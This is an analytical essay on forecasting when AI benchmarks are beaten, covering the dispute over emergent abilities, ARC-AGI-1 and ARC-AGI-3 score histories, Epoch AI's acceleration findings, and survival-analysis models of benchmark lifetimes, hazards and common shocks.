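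Readers disputed both Sempere's judgements and their relevance. One, who had worked on the AI Impacts investigation, noted that it had measured eight of Sempere's technologies, seven of which he had listed as plausibly having a big jump, and had found jumps in three. Most of the big jumps on his list that were measured were therefore not confirmed, which supports his guess that about a third would be. The commenter also suggested that a broad field has more chances to produce a jump than a narrow one, but Sempere found big jumps in 24% of the broad fields in his data and 24% of the narrow ones.

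Another commenter thought the whole distinction useless, because anyone who searches enough records can find a number that rose smoothly before an apparent jump. To this commenter, the important question was whether the change was sudden for the people who had to respond to it. This objection is much weaker for benchmark forecasts if the score, threshold and protocol are fixed in advance.

Commenters also disagreed about whether the language model GPT-3 had been a jump. Sempere thought it might have been, since OpenAI had built a much larger model sooner than he expected. One commenter replied that OpenAI had spent more money to follow a scaling law that already held, so any jump was in spending, which forecasters can model separately. Likewise, when a benchmark score rises because a developer used far more computing power on the run, as in OpenAI's higher-effort attempt at ARC-AGI-1, forecasters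 who expect budgets to grow can include part of the gain in the trend.

### Ranges that are too narrow

Evidence about forecasters gives another reason to widen the tails. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, asked readers of his website roughly 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. Half were yes-or-no questions, and half asked for a range that the reader was 90% sure would contain the answer (Carlini 2024, *You should forecast the future of AI*). One range question asked what share of the other participants in a programming contest the best AI system would beat.

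Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, analysed the readers' ranges before any of the answers were known. At most half of the ranges for the programming question can contain the answer, whatever it is. Any reader could have guaranteed being right by answering "0 to 100". Carlini found similar overconfidence on all the questions.

If 90% ranges contain the answer only half the time, and the errors are normal and centred correctly, the ranges need to be about 2.4 times as wide. This does not show that trend extrapolation needs the same correction, because Carlini's readers were giving personal opinions and some of the spread comes from disagreement about the centre. Averaging their probability distributions would give a wider forecast than most of them gave individually.

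### Whether wide tails can excuse anything

A fat-tailed forecast can be tested if it gives each benchmark a probability of falling. If every benchmark independently has a 9.9% chance of falling each year, the chance of seeing no falls in forty benchmark-years is less than 2%, so that record would be evidence that 9.9% was too high. Critics can fairly object that a forecast saying only that surprises happen is never wrong, since it allows for the benchmark both standing and falling.

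Scoring rules also penalise forecasts that give sudden jumps too much probability. Under the log score, a forecaster who says 10% each year instead of 1% scores slightly worse in every year the benchmark survives but better in the year it falls, so whether the higher forecast improves the total score depends on how often such falls happen.

The same applies to forecasts of the benchmark score itself, although the penalty depends on the scoring rule. Suppose the errors follow a normal curve. Under the log score, a forecast with twice the correct standard deviation does worse than the correct forecast by an average of 0.32 per question, and one with half the correct standard deviation does worse by 0.81. Under the continuous ranked probability score, however, doubling the standard deviation makes the expected score 16% worse, and halving it makes it only 8% worse. A forecaster graded by the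 log score therefore has more reason to err on the side of wide tails.

All of this takes many forecasts to work. One benchmark falling, or one year without a fall, isn't enough to tell a 10% forecast from a 1% forecast with much confidence, and several benchmarks falling to the same new model add little more evidence.

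## Whether ability jumps or only the score

A forecaster needs a separate term for jumps only if AI ability itself can jump. If ability rises steadily and only the score jumps, as can happen when a benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard, a better trend model would be enough. Either case can produce a chart with a long flat stretch and then a steep rise. If ability rises steadily, careful measurements taken while the score is still near zero could predict when the next resistant benchmark will fall. They could not if ability jumps, because the date would then depend on when somebody finds a new method.

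### The dispute over emergent abilities

The disagreement was originally about model size rather than dates. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) describes abilities that small language models lack and larger ones have. On some tasks, models did no better than chance up to a certain size and then did much better, so nobody could have predicted the gain by extrapolating from the smaller models.

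Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these leaps came from the choice of metric. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) reduces their argument to a curve such as $x^n$, which looks like a sudden leap if one samples it at only a few points. Suppose a correct answer consists of 20 tokens (the word fragments a model produces) and the metric gives credit only if all 20 are right. If the errors are independent, the score is the accuracy per token raised to the twentieth power:

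| Accuracy per token | Share of answers entirely right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0001% |
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Schaeffer and colleagues found that most of the metrics in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, showed no sudden gains. They also removed the apparent leaps on three tasks by changing the metric, and created artificial leaps in image-recognition networks. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, questions their test for a sudden gain, which required the total gain across model sizes to be 100 times the median difference. It adds that performance on some tasks, including modular arithmetic and French-English translation, still jumped after the change of metric.

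Wei and colleagues had already checked for this problem. On three BIG-Bench tasks that require a written answer, they replaced exact matching with metrics that give partial credit, and the sudden gains remained.

A smooth metric can also hide a sudden gain in ability, as Du and colleagues argued in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). On a four-option test, one model might ignore the question and always put 100% on the first option, while another ignores it and puts 25% on each. Both are right a quarter of the time. But if the Brier score sums the squared errors on all four options, the first model scores 1.5 and the second 0.75, where lower is better. A model can therefore halve its Brier score without learning anything about the questions, and that improvement can hide a later jump in real skill.

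Du and colleagues plotted performance against pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, instead of model size. Abilities appeared once the loss fell below a certain level, and this threshold remained when they used continuous metrics, according to a passage quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025). *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook-style account, still describes the suddenness as contested.

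The metric clearly exaggerates some jumps, but the evidence does not show that it explains all of them. Neither result helps a forecaster much in advance. The quantity that improves smoothly while the score jumps is usually the probability the model gives to the right answer, which outsiders often cannot see. The loss at which an ability appears is known only after some model has reached it.

### ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024

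ARC-AGI-1 also has an all-or-nothing metric, because a model must get every cell of the output grid right. Suppose the grid has 100 cells and errors are independent. A model that gets 97% of cells right would then solve 5% of the tasks, and one that gets 99.7% right would solve 74%. Those solve rates are close to the real scores of GPT-4o and the o3 preview. But going from 97% to 99.7% cuts the error rate tenfold, so the metric would explain only part of the jump. The independence assumption is also unrealistic, since a model that misreads a puzzle's rule will get many cells wrong at once.

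ARC Prize reported that the o3 preview scored 75.7% on the semi-private tasks with six samples per task and 87.5% with 1,024. On the 400 public tasks, it scored 82.8% and 91.5% with the same two settings.

The extra computing explains little of the jump. Using 172 times as much raised the semi-private score by 0.8 in log-odds, while going from GPT-4o to the lower-compute o3 run raised it by 4.1. But even the lower-compute run used about 335,000 tokens per task.

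The size of the step also depends on which earlier system it is measured from. The two best entries in that year's contest scored 55.5% and 53.5% on the private set. They used *test-time training*, adjusting a model's weights on each new puzzle before answering it. ARC Prize also reported that a large ensemble of low-budget contest entries reached 81%.

| Starting point | Score | Rise to 75.7% in log-odds |
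|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5% | 4.1 |
| Best system before the 2024 contest | 33% | 1.8 |
| Best 2024 contest entry | 55.5% | 0.9 |
| Ensemble of contest entries | 81% | None: already higher |

These comparisons are rough because the private and semi-private sets contain different tasks. General-purpose language models improved very sharply, but the best score by any system rose in two steps of about 0.9 each, one from test-time training and one from o3. Each step was several times larger than the earlier gains of about 0.17 a year, so the record for all systems also supports a jump, though a much smaller one than the comparison with GPT-4o suggests.

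Models that lack the new method provide a stronger sign that ability changed. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper on the third benchmark in the series, reports that the newest language models without a reasoning stage still performed poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. More than a year of further scaling had not matched the gains from reasoning in 2024.

A third explanation is that developers trained their models for the test. OpenAI had trained the o3 preview on 75% of the public training tasks, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, suggests that gains on the ARC leaderboards may come mostly from huge amounts of synthetic training data. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could have a model generate and solve similar puzzles, check the answers automatically, train on the resulting reasoning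 and repeat the process, potentially for millions of puzzles. As evidence, it cites Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which used ARC's numbering of the colours while reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the numbering. If training for the test explains a benchmark's fall, the date depends on when a developer decides to target it, and a smooth ability trend or a rate of scientific breakthroughs does not account for that decision.

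### Did AI progress speed up in 2024?

One benchmark can leap without any change in AI generally. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a change in four broader measures:

| Measure | What it tracks | Sped up? |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | One ability estimate from many benchmarks | Yes |
| METR time horizon (logarithm) | Length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time | Yes |
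| Combined maths index | Ability across several mathematics benchmarks | Yes |
| WeirdML index | Unusual machine-learning tasks, with five attempts and no outside tools | No |

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. It then compared how well each curve predicted scores up to six months beyond the data used to fit it. On the three measures that sped up, two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then progress two to three times as fast.

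This is better evidence that ability changed than ARC-AGI-1 provides, because a peculiarity of one test is unlikely to affect all three measures. But several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well, so the data do not establish that ability rose in a single step. Reasoning models also arrived at the same time as more computing per answer and heavier use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Epoch AI cannot separate these changes.

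It also warns that the three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and so provide rewards for reinforcement learning. Progress on other tasks may not have accelerated. The WeirdML result is consistent with that, but the test had only about a year of earlier data and could easily have missed a change.

Since the break, the Epoch Capabilities Index has again followed a straight line, but a steeper one. A forecaster could therefore use a jump term for rare changes of method and a trend line for the periods between them. At two to three times the old pace, a benchmark that would have taken four years to fall would take 16 to 24 months, even without the one-off jump.

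Epoch AI's result is somewhat at odds with Ho and colleagues' finding that an extrapolation from September 2024 was only slightly too low a year later. If the rate of progress had doubled immediately, the forecast should have been too low by about a year's worth of progress at the old rate. Epoch AI had more data on reasoning models and compared two families of models, while Ho and colleagues compared the record before and after a date.

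### ARC-AGI-3 in 2026

ARC-AGI-3 rose faster than ARC-AGI-1. The table gives scores on ARC Prize's plain harness:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | −5.3 |
| 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | −4.2 |
| By late July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | −2.5 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | −0.8 |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 0.5 |

ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports the 1.5% score for Opus 4.8 and adds that the model succeeded on early levels but still committed to a wrong sub-goal. ARC Prize had time to test Opus 5 at only one effort setting (*Claude Opus 5*, 2026), so the model might have scored more at a higher one.

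The scoring rule magnifies progress. The score on each level of a game is the human action count divided by the model's, squared, so a model that takes twice as many actions as a person gets 25%. Later levels also count more. In a five-level game, a model that matches the human action count gets 6.7% if it finishes only the first level and 66.7% if it finishes the first four.

But the squaring cannot explain the March scores. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human action count on a level, so a model that finished every level at the slowest permitted pace would score about 4%. Models scoring 0.5% were therefore failing to finish most levels.

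The log-odds rose by 5.8 in a little over five months. At the average rate of 0.55 units a year that Ho and colleagues estimated, ability would have risen by only about 0.24 units in that time. Steady growth in ability could produce this rise only if the spread of difficulty $s$ were about 0.04, or about 0.13 if ability grew three times as fast. Either way, the tasks would need to be almost equally hard, which seems unlikely because each game starts with a tutorial level and builds to levels that combine everything the player has learned.

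The evidence is mixed. ARC Prize observed that models tend to play at about human efficiency once they work out a game's mechanics. Working out one game can therefore raise the score on several levels at once, which makes scores rise more steeply than they would on a list of separate tasks.

The harness also affected the score. On 3 September, Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own memory features, and 96.7% even with the reasoning effort set to "none". According to TNW, the second score is 34 points above the same model's best on the plain harness.

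Official scores had also understated what earlier models could do. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves when the record grew too long. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old moves raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on a variant of one game by itself and 97.1% with a harness that researchers had designed for ARC games, but 0.0% both ways on another game.

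The harness may also have widened the gap between developers in July. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a dispute about whether ARC Prize tested OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's already had.

However, the gain is still large when OpenAI's two models are compared under similar conditions. On the plain harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra. With memory features, it rose from 38.3% to 98.6%, both at maximum effort. The second comparison probably understates the gain, because Sol's score comes from OpenAI's own test on the public games and Astra's from ARC Prize's test on the harder semi-private ones.

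The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 translated games into algebraic notation and wrote its own equations for reflections, which ARC Prize's researchers had not seen a model do. Ability may have changed in kind, or models' reasoning may have improved steadily until it was good enough for this method to work.

Later scores look more like a steep benchmark meeting gradually improving models. The table takes its scores from ARC Prize's *Results*, except for the July scores of Opus 5:

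| Model | Date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17 October | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| Claude Opus 5 (high effort) | 24 July | 88.3% | 30.16% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October | 91.3% | 97.46% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 95.8% | 100.00% |

From Inkling 2 Small to Gemini 4 Argon, the log-odds of the score rise by 0.9 on ARC-AGI-2 and by 7.3 on ARC-AGI-3. If both scores depend on one latent ability, the log-odds rise about eight times as fast with ability on ARC-AGI-3 as on ARC-AGI-2, and a modest rise in ability is enough to cross almost the whole range of ARC-AGI-3 scores. This comparison may overstate how steeply ARC-AGI-3 scores rise with ability if the highest scores came from harnesses with memory features and the lowest did not.

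### An observation that would decide the question

After a benchmark falls, either a jump in ability or a narrow spread of task difficulty can explain the same scores. A forecast recorded before the fall could distinguish the two explanations. This would require a benchmark on which scores are still near zero, a fixed harness and budget, and many attempts at each task by each new model.

Suppose a model's chance of solving a typical task rises from 0.1% to 1% in six months. With one attempt at each of 100 tasks, the expected number of successes rises from 0.1 to 1, which is easy to miss. With 100 attempts at each task, it rises from 10 to 100. If the log-odds keep rising at that rate, the score will be about 9% in another six months and 51% in a year. If forecasts like this were published in advance and proved right on several benchmarks, they would be strong evidence that ability rose steadily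 and only the score seemed to jump.

Success rates that stayed flat and then rose sharply would support the view that ability itself jumped, especially if unrelated benchmarks rose above their trends at the same time. If only one benchmark rose sharply, just after a developer had trained on similar puzzles, targeted training would be the more likely cause. Checking this requires new tasks unlike any the developer could have imitated.

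Published task-by-task results are useful, but most record only a single pass or fail. ARC Prize lists the outcome of each public ARC-AGI-2 task for Claude Opus 5 at two effort settings. On two of the 120 tasks, the model passed at the lower setting and failed at the higher one, so chance probably affects individual results. A single attempt also cannot distinguish a task that a model solves once in a hundred tries from one it can never solve, which is the important distinction when scores are near zero.

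## Whether a vulnerable benchmark can be recognised before it falls

A forecaster who accepts that ability can jump still has to decide which benchmarks a jump would bring down. Raising the probability of a sudden fall lowers the forecaster's score on every benchmark that does not fall, so doing so helps most if the forecaster can limit it to benchmarks that are vulnerable to a new method.

Suppose half of all benchmarks are vulnerable, with a 30% chance of falling within a year, and the other half have a 2% chance. A forecaster who can't tell them apart and always says 16% gets an average log score of 0.440, where lower is better. Perfect sorting improves this to 0.354. Forecasting 30% or 2% based on a sign no better than chance worsens it to 0.568, a larger change than the gain from perfect sorting. The sign has to be right about 80% of the time to match the score from always forecasting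 16%. If it is right only 65% of the time, the forecaster should say 20% and 12% instead.

### Hazards that change with age

The constant hazard estimated earlier treats every benchmark alike at every age. The *Weibull* curve relaxes this with one extra number, a shape parameter $k$:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}, \qquad h(t) = \frac{k}{\lambda}\left(\frac{t}{\lambda}\right)^{k-1}.$$

The scale $\lambda$ sets how long lifetimes are. If $k=1$ the hazard is constant. Hamilton (2026), who fits the curve to AI agents' success on tasks of different lengths, compares $k>1$ to a car part wearing out. With $k<1$ the hazard falls, so having survived is a reason to expect further survival. The table shows the chance of a fall within twelve months for three shapes, each with a median lifetime of 20 months:

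| Age of the benchmark | $k=0.6$ | $k=1$ | $k=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 40% | 34% | 28% |
| 24 months | 19% | 34% | 53% |
| 60 months | 14% | 34% | 68% |

Fitting the Weibull curve to the fifteen lifetimes by maximum likelihood gives $k \approx 1.1$, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.7 to 1.7, so the data don't show whether the hazard rises or falls with age. The Weibull may also be the wrong choice, because its hazard can move in only one direction, while the benchmark falls in the table cluster in the second year. A log-logistic curve with a slope above one looks closer to this pattern, because its hazard rises and then falls.

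### Features that multiply the hazard

To use a sign of vulnerability, a forecaster needs a rule for how much it raises the hazard. The *proportional hazards* model starts from a baseline hazard $h_0(t)$ and multiplies it by a fixed factor for benchmarks with the feature. If $x$ is 1 for those benchmarks and 0 for the others,

$$h(t \mid x) = h_0(t)\,e^{\beta x}.$$

The factor $e^{\beta}$ is the *hazard ratio*. If the baseline hazard is 0.34 a year and the feature doubles it, the chance of a fall within a year rises from 29% to 49%. The statistician David Cox showed how to estimate the ratio without assuming how the baseline hazard changes over time.

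With only thirteen falls, assuming a constant baseline is good enough for a rough check. The next table divides the fifteen lifetimes by three features visible at launch. One feature, whether a test is easy for most people, is a judgement. Nine tests are counted as easy, including the pronoun, reading and grid-puzzle tests.

| Feature | Hazard with it | Hazard without it | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
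|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for most people | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.6 (0.2 to 1.9) |
| Best score under 10% at launch | 0.41 | 0.30 | 1.3 (0.4 to 4.1) |
| Launched since 2023 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 2.9 (1.0 to 9.0) |

None of these intervals excludes a ratio of 1. Benchmarks that started near zero fell no more slowly than the others, so a very low first score is little evidence that a benchmark will last. A forecaster would need about 16 falls among benchmarks with a feature and 16 among those without it to show that an estimated ratio of 2 differs from 1.

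### Weak and strong benchmarks in one group

Benchmarks also differ in ways nobody records. Statisticians use *frailty* for an unmeasured factor that makes some cases fail sooner than others. It is why a mixture of easy and hard benchmarks shows a falling hazard. Bartlett, Magirr and Morris (2026), in *Hazard ratios and their causal interpretation*, illustrate this with patients, half of whom carry an undiscovered genetic risk. Their numbers work equally well for benchmarks. Suppose that out of 1,000 benchmarks, 500 are weak, with a constant hazard of 0.5 a year, and 500 are strong, with a constant hazard of 0.1:

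| Years since launch | Still standing | Share of these that are weak | Hazard of the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 50% | 0.30 |
| 1 | 756 | 40% | 0.26 |
| 2 | 593 | 31% | 0.22 |
| 5 | 344 | 12% | 0.15 |
| 10 | 187 | 2% | 0.11 |

Only the group's hazard falls here, not any single benchmark's.

If each benchmark became less likely to fall as it aged, a forecaster would need little besides its age. If the group is instead a mixture of weak and strong benchmarks, a feature that separated them on launch day would replace the single 24% forecast for the first year with forecasts of 39% for the weak ones and 10% for the strong ones.

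Lifetimes alone can't show whether each benchmark's hazard declines over time or whether benchmarks simply differ in how vulnerable they are. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves a similar result for agents. A curve of success against task length that seems to show a declining hazard also fits a mixture of tasks with constant or even rising hazards. Zhao's remedy is to run the same task repeatedly and see how often the runs agree, which isn't possible for benchmarks because each has only one first fall. Zhao also cites econometric work that separates the explanations using observed features when each case has a single lifetime. For benchmarks, these features are the candidate signs of vulnerability.

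Frailty also makes a good sign look worse with time. Hazards are called nonproportional when their ratio changes over time, and *Nonproportional hazards and unobserved heterogeneity in clustered survival data* points out that frailty alone can shrink the ratio in the same way as a real weakening of the effect. Suppose a sign doubles the hazard of every benchmark, from 0.25 to 0.5 for weak ones and from 0.05 to 0.1 for strong ones. Among benchmarks still standing after five years, the measured ratio is only 1.4, because most of the weak benchmarks with the sign have already fallen. Testing signs on famous old benchmarks will therefore tend to understate how well the signs work at launch.

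### Sixty benchmarks at one moment

Akhtar and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to find features that go with a benchmark's decline. A team of 23 annotators recorded the age, size, format, origin and known faults of 60 text benchmarks, and the scores of the top five models on each. From these scores they computed a *saturation index*. Let $s_1$ be the best score and $s_5$ the fifth best. The index is

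$$S_{\text{index}} = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\mathrm{SE}}, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1)+s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}},$$

where $n$ is the number of questions. An index near 1 means that the top models are too close together to rank. They counted a benchmark as saturated at 0.7 or more, and 29 of the 60 were, 14 of them above 0.9.

The formula uses $\sqrt{n}$ where the ordinary standard error uses $n$, a choice meant to keep huge test sets from dominating the results. On MATH-500, a 500-question version of MATH, the top five scores run from 99.2% to 98.2%, and the published index is 0.92, or "very high". With the ordinary standard error it would be 0.14, or "low". Across all 60 benchmarks, that change kept the order much the same (a rank correlation of 0.92) but left only 18% in the same one of five categories, so the count of 29 depends heavily on the choice of $\sqrt{n}$.

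The index can't distinguish saturation from stagnation because its formula contains no ceiling. LiveBench has an index of 0.99 with top scores around 79%, which the paper interprets as probable stagnation. Five models scoring between 3% and 5% on a 100-question test would get 0.95. Some of the 29 benchmarks could therefore be resistant ones that are about to fall to a new method, rather than ones that have already fallen.

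Their findings on the individual features were mostly negative:

- **Age:** The rise with age, from 42.9% of benchmarks under two years old to 54.5% of those over five, was not statistically significant.
- **Private test sets:** Private and public benchmarks had similar indices. Only four were private, so if hiding the questions halved the saturation rate, the expected difference would be one benchmark.
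- **Answer format:** Multiple-choice and open-ended tests did about equally well.
- **Popularity:** Citations had no significant association with saturation after adjusting for age.
- **Size:** Larger test sets were less saturated, but part of this is arithmetic, because the index divides by an error that shrinks as $n$ grows.
- **Authorship:** Tests curated by experts had lower saturation at comparable ages. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that this may help, and that age may still explain some of it.

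They described ARC-AGI as one of the benchmarks that remained unsaturated despite long exposure. But the o3 preview had passed 85% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2024, so a benchmark can fall without saturating if one model is far ahead of the rest.

None of these percentages is a hazard. Suppose half of the benchmarks that are exactly five years old have fallen. A constant hazard of 0.14 a year would produce this, and so would a mixture in which half fell in the first year and the rest can never fall. A benchmark still standing has a 13% chance of falling next year in the first case and no chance in the second. A snapshot also can't separate the effect of age from that of launch date, because older benchmarks launched earlier. It therefore can't show whether 2025's benchmarks differ in design from 2019's, or whether the hazard has risen for all of them. Saturation, unlike a first fall, can also reverse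 when a new model pulls ahead.

Records over time are more informative than a single snapshot. Of the 1,079 series that Ott and colleagues examined, 241 stayed flat before a burst, and any snapshot from the flat stretch would have made them look stagnated. Ott and colleagues list three causes of a flat stretch: researchers lack the technique, have lost interest, or have reached the benchmark's ceiling. Only the first requires a new method. A benchmark that researchers have lost interest in can fall as soon as someone tries an existing one.

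### Signs of vulnerability in three cases

Many people would call a benchmark vulnerable if it is easy for humans, few have seriously attempted it, nobody has yet tried some available tool or large amounts of computing per question on it, or it has just acquired a big prize. Three long-lived benchmarks provide a first test of these signs. The Winograd Schema Challenge fell after 104 months and ARC-AGI-1 after 61, while adversarial CIFAR-10 had not fallen after 90.

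| Sign | Winograd schemas | ARC-AGI-1 | Adversarial CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Few serious attempts | Yes | Until 2024 | No |
| Untried tool or computing | Yes, but clear only later | Yes, and stated early | Not obviously |
| Prize money | $25,000 in 2016 | $600,000 in 2024 | No comparable prize |
| Outcome | Fell | Fell | Standing |

All three benchmarks were known from the start to be easy for people, so that does not distinguish them. The Winograd schemas' designers chose sentences that a reader resolves without effort, and the changes to the CIFAR-10 images are too small to confuse a person. On ARC-AGI-1, the first two people to try the private tasks scored 97% and 98%, according to Chollet and colleagues.

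Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that models use up a test's easy questions first, leaving its value in a "hard tail" that only elite experts can write. They rank difficulty by how likely a competent human expert is to answer correctly. By that measure nearly all of ARC-AGI-1 was easy, yet it outlasted GPQA Diamond, which experts wrote to be hard, by four years. This counts against the theory, which may still hold if difficulty means difficulty for models, but then a forecaster can't judge difficulty by reading the questions.

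Prize money is an ambiguous sign of vulnerability because it can attract effort to a benchmark, but an unclaimed prize suggests that the benchmark is hard. The 2016 Winograd contest drew a handful of entries, and the best got 58% right. The benchmark fell three years later, with no prize on offer, to a language model trained on a large new collection of similar problems. For ARC-AGI-1, contests with $20,000 and $100,000 in prizes preceded the 2024 contest, which drew 1,430 teams. Chollet and colleagues took the unclaimed $600,000 as strong evidence that the solution did not yet exist. OpenAI's model reached 87.5% on the semi-private tasks 15 days after the date of their assessment. It was not a contest entry, so the prize can have helped only by drawing attention to the benchmark.

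The best warning sign was that nobody had yet tried using much more computing on a benchmark, and people had pointed this out for ARC-AGI-1 in advance. Chollet suggested in 2019 that neural networks guiding a search through programs could solve the tasks. By the autumn of 2024, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had reached 43% by having GPT-4o write about 2,000 programs per task and testing them on each puzzle's worked examples. ARC Prize compared this with OpenAI's newly released o1 and argued that accuracy keeps rising with the logarithm of computing whenever something can check the answers. A forecaster could have concluded that ARC-AGI-1 was vulnerable to any developer willing to spend enough on computing.

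Few people went on to conclude that the benchmark was about to fall. Chollet and colleagues expected every leading AI system to adopt such search methods "over the next 12 to 24 months". The text of their report describes the situation as of 5 December, but the published copy dates from January 2025, after the fall. ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), posted two days before the fall, put the best public score at 53.6% under the words "New ideas still needed". ARC Prize tested o3 itself and may already have had results by then, so the post is weak evidence of what its staff expected. However, Chollet called the outcome a "surprising and important step-function increase" in a statement that Willison (2024) reproduces.

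The best entry in the 2020 contest solved 20% of the private tasks, but 49% were solved by at least one entry, a gap that attracted little attention. When different entries succeed on different tasks, much of the benchmark is already within reach of some method, and a system that combines or searches over methods can gain quickly. Unlike most signs of vulnerability, this gap can be computed before the benchmark falls by anyone who has the results of every entry.

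Three cases are too few to validate these signs. If a sign were a coin flip in each case, it would match the outcomes (yes, yes, no) one time in eight, and at least one of four such signs would match them 41% of the time. The people who chose the signs also already knew how the cases had turned out. In a fair test, a panel would label a few dozen benchmarks that haven't yet fallen, publish the labels now, and later count how many benchmarks with each label fell.

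*From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives a reason to expect little from such a test. It argues that new paradigms are hard to predict, which makes forecasts beyond them "quite vacuous", and that researchers may recognise a new paradigm only after scaling it up. This is a good objection to forecasting a new method years ahead, but it applies less in the months after a method first appears and before it is used on a particular benchmark. OpenAI released o1-preview about three months before o3's result. It scored 18% on ARC-AGI-1, compared with 5% for GPT-4o using the same simple prompting, a rise of 1.4 in log-odds.

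### One method, several falls

OpenAI's reasoning models affected other benchmarks besides ARC-AGI-1. Ho and colleagues describe them as a paradigm shift and the likely reason for a change in the trend of general ability. Reasoning models caused all six falls since June 2024 in the table of lifetimes. Something similar happened between June and November 2019, when three language models pretrained on large amounts of text (XLNet, T5 and RoBERTa) brought down GLUE, SuperGLUE and the Winograd schemas.

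A *common shock* is a single new method that brings down several benchmarks at about the same time. Survival models can represent it with a *shared frailty*, an unseen factor that multiplies the hazard of every member of a group. *Time to first antenatal care contact and pooled prevalence among reproductive-age women*, a medical study, uses a shared frailty for people in the same cluster. For benchmarks, the group could be all those still unbeaten in a given year.

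Ten benchmarks could each have a 20% chance of falling within a year in two different ways. In the first, the falls are independent. In the second, a shock in one year out of five raises every benchmark's chance to 60%, and the chance is 10% in other years, which still averages 20%.

| | Independent falls | Common shocks |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given benchmark falls | 20% | 20% |
| Chance that none of the ten falls | 11% | 28% |
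| Chance that five or more fall | 3% | 17% |

Forecasts for a single benchmark are the same in both versions, but a year's results contain much less information in the second. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the outcomes of any two benchmarks, $n$ of them are worth about

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent cases. Here $\rho$ is 0.25, so ten benchmarks are worth 3.1 cases, and even a thousand watched in the same year would be worth only four.

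Counting the 2019 wave and the reasoning wave as one case each would reduce the number of falls from thirteen to six. The estimated hazard would stay at 0.34, but the 95% interval for the chance that a benchmark falls within a year would widen from 16–42% to about 12–48%. This adjustment probably overcorrects, since the reasoning wave has lasted almost two years and involved several developers.

A common shock can also serve as a warning, even to a forecaster who didn't foresee the method behind it. In the example, seeing one benchmark fall raises the probability that this is a shock year from 20% to 60%, and the chance that each of the others falls from 20% to 40%. In the clearest trial of this warning, a forecaster who doubled the chances for 2025 would have been right about the method but too early. Two benchmarks fell to the o3 preview in December 2024, but none of the four benchmarks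 in the table that were under observation during 2025 fell that year. SWE-bench Verified and ARC-AGI-2 fell in April 2026.

### Whether lifetimes are shortening

Dividing the same 38.6 benchmark-years by calendar date shows how uneven the falls have been:

| Period | Benchmark-years | Falls | Hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–2017 | 9.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2018–2019 | 6.3 | 4 | 0.64 |
| 2020–2021 | 6.4 | 0 | 0 |
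| 2022–2023 | 8.2 | 2 | 0.24 |
| 2024–2025 | 6.8 | 3 | 0.44 |
| 2026, to September | 1.9 | 4 | 2.1 |

The hazard is clearly higher in 2026 than before, but 2.1 is too high an estimate. It counts Humanity's Last Exam and adversarial CIFAR-10 only up to their last recorded scores. If neither had fallen by September 2026, the year would have 3.0 benchmark-years of observation and a hazard of 1.3. The list also favours famous benchmarks, and a test launched in 2025 may have become famous because it fell.

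Changing the definition of when a benchmark falls can also create or hide a trend. Esposito and Zhang repeat a report that models passed human level on SuperGLUE within eighteen months. Comparing that with ARC-AGI-3's six months would make it look as if benchmark lifetimes had shrunk to a third, but the best score took five months to pass 85% on SuperGLUE and six on ARC-AGI-3.

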